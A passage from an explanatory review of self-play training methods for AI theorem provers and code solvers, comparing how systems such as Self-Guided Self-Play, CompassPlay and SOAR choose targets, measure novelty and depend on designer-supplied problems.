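The number of theorems a solver can prove can also be misleading, since the solver could raise it by mastering endless variations on an arithmetic problem. Chen and Li therefore propose counting the theorems within a few steps of something the solver can prove. If two solvers can each prove six theorems, the one whose six are closer together has fewer new theorems within reach. Chen and Li suggest a proposer that chooses neighbouring theorems to increase this wider count.

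This measure would penalise repetition without anyone having to choose targets. But it scores every nearby theorem equally, so a lemma that mathematicians need counts no more than an obscure one. Bailey and colleagues' experiment suggests that this matters in practice, because their proposer without targets wrote many provable theorems that didn't help prove the ones they wanted.

### Who chooses the targets, and how much novelty is left

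The systems need different things from the designer:

| System | What the designer supplies | Does the proposer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Guided Self-Play | 3,323 theorem statements | Yes, one unproved theorem at a time |
| Test-Time Self-Play | One problem statement | Yes |
| CompassPlay, coding | 32 problems with full solutions | No |
| CompassPlay, theorems | 3,323 theorem statements | Yes, one proved theorem at a time |
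| SOAR | Hard problems with answers | No |

Thirty-two solved problems take much less work to assemble than a training set, but with so few, each one has a large influence. *CompassPlay* doesn't report trying a different 32, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the selection. The gradient comes from complete written solutions, so a task could align with their style or format as well as their mathematics.

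With a large set of targets, the designer's work shifts to selecting them, and models did much of the selection too. Bailey and colleagues started from problems that software had translated into Lean, removed those that were easy for existing provers or that the provers could prove false, and drew 5,000 at random. They then used GPT-5 mini to find and remove the remaining impossible theorems, which left 3,323. Any false theorem that got past these checks would stay in the set, and the proposer would keep writing practice problems for it in every round.

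Hiding the targets prevents direct copying, but the designer can then influence the subject of the proposals only through their effect on the solver. SOAR can reward an ill-posed question if practising it improves the solver. A designer who wants readable, sensible tasks as well as a better solver would need another check, such as the guide.

Targets also limit how much a system can discover. Self-Guided Self-Play writes practice problems only for targets the solver has not yet proved, so its proposer would have nothing left to do if the solver proved them all. Its guide is also fixed, and Bailey and colleagues expect that harder targets will require a guide that learns which practice problems are useful. They suggest training it on the problems that came shortly before a successful proof. People would then not have to update the rubric, but the guide would learn only from success on the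 chosen theorems, so its training would not reward new ideas that helped with none of them.
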